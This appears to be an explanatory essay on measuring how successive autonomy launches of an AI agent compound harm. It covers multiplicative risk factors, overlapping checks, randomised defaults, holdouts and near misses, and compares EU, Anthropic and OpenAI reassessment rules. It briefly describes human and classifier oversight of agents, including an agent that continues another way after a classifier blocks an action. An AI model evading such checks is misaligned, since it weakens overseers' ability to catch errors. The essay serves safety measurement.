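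Meta tests changes on reserved servers before release, repeating each test many times, and then monitors the software in use. The monitoring system measures each subroutine, a small part of a program, as well as the whole program. If a subroutine uses 0.1% of the processing power, a 0.005% rise in the total is a 5% rise in that subroutine, which is much easier to see. These measurements can cause false alarms, for example when engineers move code between subroutines without making the program slower.

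The note-taking team could similarly record which part of the app caused each loss. Suppose a launch affects only the merging of duplicate notes, and merging causes 1% of all losses. An average launch's harm, a 0.45% rise in total losses, would then be a 45% rise in losses from merging. Because the smaller count has less random error, detecting the harm would take about 1.6 million users per group instead of 160 million, and the app has that many.

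## Measuring the combined risk of added autonomy

The note-taking team's 193 launches all affected one number, the rate of lost notes. The effects of launches that add autonomy are harder to combine, because each launch can affect a different step between a task and a harm, and these effects multiply.

### Four factors

Over a year, the team turns its tidying assistant into an agent that starts some tasks itself, shares notes with other people and works overnight. Its harm rate is

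harm rate = tasks × consequential actions per task × errors per action × chance that nobody catches the error.

A consequential action is one that does damage if it is wrong, such as deleting a note or sending it to someone. Catching an error means stopping it, or undoing it before it does harm.

| Factor | Start of year | End of year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per user in two weeks | 10 | 16 | × 1.6 |
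| Consequential actions per task | 0.5 | 0.8 | × 1.6 |
| Errors per 1,000 consequential actions | 1 | 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Chance that nobody catches an error | 10% | 25% | × 2.5 |
| Harmful errors per 1,000 users | 0.5 | 2.2 | × 4.5 |

The agent now makes 30% fewer errors per action, yet it does 4.5 times as much harm. If the team had tested each change separately against the January version, it would have measured effects of +60%, +60%, −30% and +150%. Adding these effects would give only 3.4 times as much harm. Multiplying the ratios or adding the log changes gives the right answer.

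Harm per task rose only 2.8-fold because it leaves out the growth in the number of tasks. If a launch makes the agent start twice as many tasks, the number of people harmed doubles but harm per task stays the same, so a team that tracks only harm per task will miss the increase. The metric is still useful for judging whether the extra work is worth the harm.

Most autonomy launches mainly affect one factor:

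| Launch | Factor it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Tasks that repeat on a schedule | More tasks |
| Access to email, files or a browser | More consequential actions per task |
| Longer sessions | More consequential actions per task |
| Use on unfamiliar or difficult work | More errors per action |
| Working overnight or on a remote machine | Higher chance that nobody catches an error |
| Automatic checks in place of approval | Chance that nobody catches an error, up or down |
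| A better model | Fewer errors per action, but possibly more tasks as people come to trust it |

### How much autonomy people grant

Some of these factors can change without any launch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports figures from a period when Claude Code users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the program approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

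Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models probably do not explain all of it. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

More automatic approval does not necessarily mean less supervision. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but an interruption can come too late to prevent an irreversible action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for outside developers are irreversible. At that rate, the chance of at least one irreversible action is 33% in a task with 50 actions and 80%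 in a task with 200.

The 20% and 40% figures come from people at different stages, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Claude classified the actions itself to produce the 0.8% estimate, using records that may not show every human check.

Some agents now rarely ask for help. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports that its agent interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode. In that mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions, and when it blocks one, the agent can often find a safer way to continue. The low rate could mean that the classifier works well or that it misses unsafe actions.

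Multiplying the averages of the four factors underestimates the harm if the people who delegate most also check least. Suppose the agent makes one error per task. Half of the app's users run 4 tasks and miss 5% of errors, while the other half run 16 tasks and miss 15%. Multiplying the averages, 10 tasks and 10%, gives 1.0 missed error per user, but the true average is (4 × 0.05 + 16 × 0.15) / 2 = 1.3. The team should calculate the harm rate for each kind of user before averaging.

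### Two checks that each catch 90% of errors

Suppose two checks protect users from wrong deletions. A person approves each deletion, and a program compares the note with its supposed duplicate. If each check independently catches 90% of errors, 1% of errors (10% of 10%) get through both.

Removing either of the two checks raises the share of errors that get through from 1% to 10%, an increase of 9 percentage points. If the team adds the two increases to the original 1%, it predicts that removing both checks would let 19% through. Removing both actually lets all the errors through.

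Running the tests one after the other would reveal this interaction, as it would others. The first test compares 1% with 10%. If the team launches that change anyway, the second compares 10% with 100%. The increases of 9 and 90 points then add up to the full increase of 99 points.

Tests that run at the same time may not. If each test removes its check from a share *p* of users, chosen independently, then each measures an average increase of

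(1 − *p*) × 9 + *p* × 90 points,

because a share *p* of its users have also lost the other check.

| Share of users in each treatment group | Increase each test measures | Predicted total without both checks |
|---|---|---|
| No user is in both tests | 9 points | 19% |
| 5% | 13 points | 27% |
| 50% | 49.5 points | 100% |

With even splits the sum is exactly right. Tests on small slices, or tests that exclude each other's users, greatly underestimate it.

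Multiplying the ratios also works here, since two tenfold increases turn 1% into 100%, but only if the checks are independent. If both checks miss the same 10% of errors, perhaps the subtlest ones, 10% get through with both checks and 10% with either one alone. Two separate tests would each correctly show that removing one check does no harm, but a team that removed both checks based on those results would let every error through.

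People may also check deletions less carefully when they know a program checks them too, so the catch rate the team measured when people were the only check may no longer apply.

Tests can also miss increases in rare errors. Suppose the agent tries to delete a whole notebook by mistake for 1 user in 10,000 during a two-week test with 500,000 users per group. That makes 50 attempts per group, of which 0.5 get through with both checks, 5 with one and 50 with none. A test of removing one check would flag the tenfold increase only about 28% of the time. If the team tests removing each check at the same time, on separate users, there is about an even chance that neither test flags the increase. If it removes one check and then tests removing the other, the second test compares 5 deletions with 50 and is almost certain to stop the launch.

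### Randomising the default

To measure the combined risk of the whole year's added autonomy, the team needs a holdout group that stays at the earlier level. It can't compare people who chose different levels, because users who choose more autonomy differ from other users.

The team can instead randomise the default setting and let people change it. Most people keep the default. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, most users stayed on the lower level, even after the company added notices and an easier way to switch.

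Suppose one group starts with automatic approval and the other with manual approval. In the first group 10% switch to manual, and in the second 40% switch to automatic, so 90% and 40% end up using automatic approval. Harmful errors affect 1.3 users per 1,000 in the first group and 1.0 in the second. The default changed the setting for only half of the users, so the effect on those people is

(1.3 − 1.0) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.6 per 1,000.

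This assumes that the default affects harm only by changing which setting people use, and that nobody deliberately picks the opposite of what they are given. The 0.3 difference needs neither assumption and is the relevant figure for deciding which default to ship. Neither figure measures how automatic approval affects people who would choose it under either default, and they may face the greatest risk.

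The comparison also weakens as people gain experience. If the share of the manual group that switches to automatic grows from 40% to 70%, the gap in automatic use between the groups shrinks from 50 points to 20. The team would then need about six times as many users for the same precision.

For this reason the team should also keep a smaller group on the permissions the agent had at the start of the year. People in that group cannot turn on overnight work or let the agent share notes. Comparing them with everyone else measures the effect of the whole expansion, including the permissions users chose to turn on. Because the restriction disadvantages people in this group, it should be small and should get every safety fix.

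Where people share work, the team should randomise whole organisations, as with shared editing. In many companies an administrator chooses everyone's permissions anyway. The loss of precision can be larger than for ordinary features, because one badly configured agent can cause the same error for a whole office. With 20 people per organisation, randomising organisations multiplies the standard error by 2.6 if the correlation between colleagues is 0.3, compared with 1.4 if it is 0.05.

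### Counting actions and near misses

A holdout group provides almost no information about disasters that affect one user in a million, so the team should also count the steps that lead to them. Consequential actions are common enough to measure precisely. At the start of the year, a group of 200,000 users generates a million such actions in two weeks. An increase in the number that nobody reviews beforehand shows that the product depends more on the agent being right, though the increase is not itself a harm.

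Near misses are closer to the harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise".

In the notebook example, suppose the program checks first and catches 45 of the 50 wrong deletions. The person sees the remaining five and rejects 4.5 on average. If the team removes the program, the person rejects 45 on average. The team can't miss that tenfold rise in rejections, but the rise in losses from 0.5 to 5 is probably easier to miss.

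If the team removes the person instead, recorded near misses fall from 49.5 to 45 even though losses rise tenfold, because the program still catches 45 and nobody catches the other 4.5. The team should therefore report near misses separately for each check. It should also have reviewers examine a random sample of the agent's finished actions in every group, so that the count does not depend on which checks users still have.

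### When people refuse the older version

In 2026 measuring AI's effect on programmers became difficult because people no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found from early 2025 data that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted over 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each.

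This time AI appeared to speed developers up. Returning developers finished tasks 18% faster (interval: 38% faster to 9% slower), and new developers finished them 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers both figures unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time hard to measure.

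In a product holdout, the direction of the bias depends on when people refuse. If heavy delegators never join a volunteer trial, both groups lack them, and the trial probably underestimates the harm from autonomy. If they leave after random assignment, only the restricted group loses them, and the trial exaggerates the harm. Suppose one user in ten gives the agent 55 tasks and the rest give it 5, for an average of 10. If all the heavy users leave the restricted group, the average there falls to 5. The other group would then have twice as many tasks per user, and roughly twice the harm, even if the extra permissions had no effect.

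Counting everyone who was in the group from the start does not fully solve this, because people who leave may take the same work to another company's agent, where the team cannot see the harm. A default that people can change loses fewer of them, since those who dislike it can switch instead of leaving. The team should use the default for its long comparison, restrict permissions for shorter periods, and report how many people left each group.

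METR is considering similar trade-offs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but it would lose more participants and reduce statistical power.

### Retired models and people outside the experiment

If the note-taking company rents its model from another firm, that firm can withdraw last year's model during the holdout. The holdout group then has to move to the new model, but it can keep the old permissions. From that point, the comparison measures the effect of permissions under the new model and no longer includes the effect of changing the model.

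If both models are available for a while, the team can test all four combinations of old and new model with old and new permissions. This is worth doing before the old model is retired, because a better model with more permissions may do more or less harm than either change alone would suggest.

An agent can also harm people who have never used the app. Someone who receives a stranger's private notes belongs to neither group and may not know where to complain. The team can count such errors against the sender's group only if it finds them, so it should also review a random sample of outgoing messages.

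Some harms depend on the total number of agents at work. If agents send so many messages that people stop reading them, recipients suffer whichever experimental group the senders are in. The EU chapter lists interactions with other AI systems among its sources of risk. To measure such harms with an experiment, a company would need to randomise whole communities that have little contact with each other.

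### Re-running a fixed set of tasks

A team that cannot keep an old version in use can still compare versions by giving each one the same tasks. Engineers need to run the tasks before a model is retired and save the complete records, including every action the agent took, so that they can later score old and new versions by the same standard.

The tasks have to stay the same, as a study of release checks shows. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes four weeks of work on an AI marketing assistant that was not yet in public use. An automatic test suite ran 38 times over more than 20 internal releases. It scored each version on task success, speed, safety, memory of the conversation and whether answers cited evidence, and recommended release, a pause or a return to the previous version. It rejected the first two versions tested, which cited evidence in only half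 of the cases that required it, and approved the other 36.

Task success fell over the four weeks, and the trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). Maiorano attributes the decline to harder tests, because the suite grew from 59 to 133 tests as engineers added difficult cases. It is impossible to tell from the overall trend alone whether the suite got harder or the product got worse, but the individual results help. This table groups the main runs by suite size.

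| Tests in the suite | Runs | Average success | First run | Last run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 9 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 86 | 9 | 97.8% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 88 | 4 | 97.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| 106 | 8 | 96.5% | 93.4% | 99.1% |
| 133 | 2 | 97.0% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

Success dropped each time the suite grew and recovered while its size stayed the same, which supports Maiorano's explanation. But the recoveries may partly reflect engineers fixing the cases they had just added, which would improve the score more than the product. A team can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the original 59 tests separately in every run and by keeping another set that engineers never see.

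The checks in this study use fixed limits, such as at least 80% task success, so they do not have a moving baseline. A product that starts near 100% success can still get much worse before it reaches the limit. The assistant's 95th-percentile response time was 8.5 seconds in the first run and 13.8 seconds in the last, and every run passed because the limit was 15 seconds.

A suite of 133 tests also cannot measure rare errors. An agent that makes a serious error in 1 task out of 1,000 will most likely make none in the suite. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 16,000 runs per version, by the sample-size formula. Each extra test added about six seconds in Maiorano's study, so 16,000 runs would take about 27 hours in sequence and much less in parallel. The team could reach 16,000 with 800 tasks run 20 times each, but the repetition would only make the result more precise for those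 800 tasks.

Fixed tasks can measure only two of the four factors, consequential actions per task and errors per action. The number of tasks has to come from usage records. The chance that users miss an error has to come from tests with real users, for instance by occasionally showing volunteers a harmless planted mistake and recording whether they notice. Multiplying the four estimates gives a rough harm rate for each version. This only partly replaces a holdout, because people also change what they ask an agent to do. Some of METR's developers said they had started choosing different kinds of tasks to suit AI's strengths, so last year's task set may no longer represent their work.

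### When small changes require a new assessment

Developers of the most powerful models assess them for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, before release. Each developer also needs a rule for deciding when later changes have made that assessment out of date. These rules address the same problem of accumulation, though they do not cover lost notes.

The EU chapter is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it run quick evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute, number of users or access to tools. They must carry out a full assessment before first release, and again if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change or event has "materially undermined" their reasons for calling the risk acceptable. The chapter's examples include further training, additional tools, more computing power per answer,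 new uses, serious incidents and near misses. If the company itself makes the change, it must finish the assessment before the change reaches the market. The chapter also names the degree of autonomy as a source of risk.

Companies must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if nothing relevant has changed since the last report, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared. This makes it harder to skip updates for a series of models by comparing each one only with the one before it. Companies may still disregard minor gains in capability that cause no material increase in risk.

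Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) schedules a risk report every three to six months, covering all the company's public models. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Each new analysis raises the level that the next model has to exceed. A series of modest improvements might never trigger an extra analysis. Giving an existing model more permissions would not trigger one either. The regular reports guard against this because they assess the total remaining risk and review changes to the protections since the previous report.

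OpenAI uses fixed capability levels. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a system that reaches the "High" level, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". A fixed level does not move with each release, so if the company keeps measuring, it will eventually detect when small gains add up to cross it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the EU code and a Californian law. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

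| | Regular schedule | What triggers an extra assessment | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU chapter | Six months, with exceptions | Material changes in the model, its tools or its use, and serious incidents or near misses | The reasons in the latest report |
| Anthropic | Three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model | All models with a published risk analysis |

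Neither the EU chapter nor Anthropic's policy counts launches or sets a numerical threshold for added autonomy. Words such as "materially" and "significantly" leave the company to judge the combined effect. Engineers who consider each new tool separately can honestly conclude every time that the change is immaterial.

A product team can use the four factors to set a measurable trigger for a full assessment. It records the estimated effect of each launch on each factor, multiplies these effects together, and carries out the assessment when the result exceeds, say, 1.5 times its value at the last full assessment. If every launch raises the harm rate by 5%, the ninth launch triggers the assessment. Like a harm budget, this method depends on estimates that may be wrong, so a calendar date should also trigger an assessment.

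### Judging each release by its added risk

AI companies sometimes defend a release by comparing its risk with that of their own previous model or competitors' products. But each release can add little risk while the total keeps rising, as with any moving baseline.

Suppose each company's safeguards block a dangerous request 90% of the time, independently of the others, and a determined person tries every company once. The person succeeds 10% of the time with one company, 19% with two, 27% with three and 34% with four. Each new company adds less risk than the one before, so it can argue more convincingly that its own contribution is small.

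Anthropic makes limited use of this kind of reasoning. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. OpenAI has a related provision under which it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

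Critics of the new policy have focused on the loss of a firm commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

The disagreement depends largely on whether competitors would release their systems anyway. Anthropic's comparison is to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If those risks are unavoidable, refusing to release a similar model protects few people. But if each company's releases push the others to move faster, earlier releases caused some of the existing risk, and treating that risk as fixed makes each new release seem to add less risk than it does.

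The policy partly protects against losing sight of the total risk. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk others already pose. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company can thus signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still go ahead. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, but then there is no competitor's risk to compare with.
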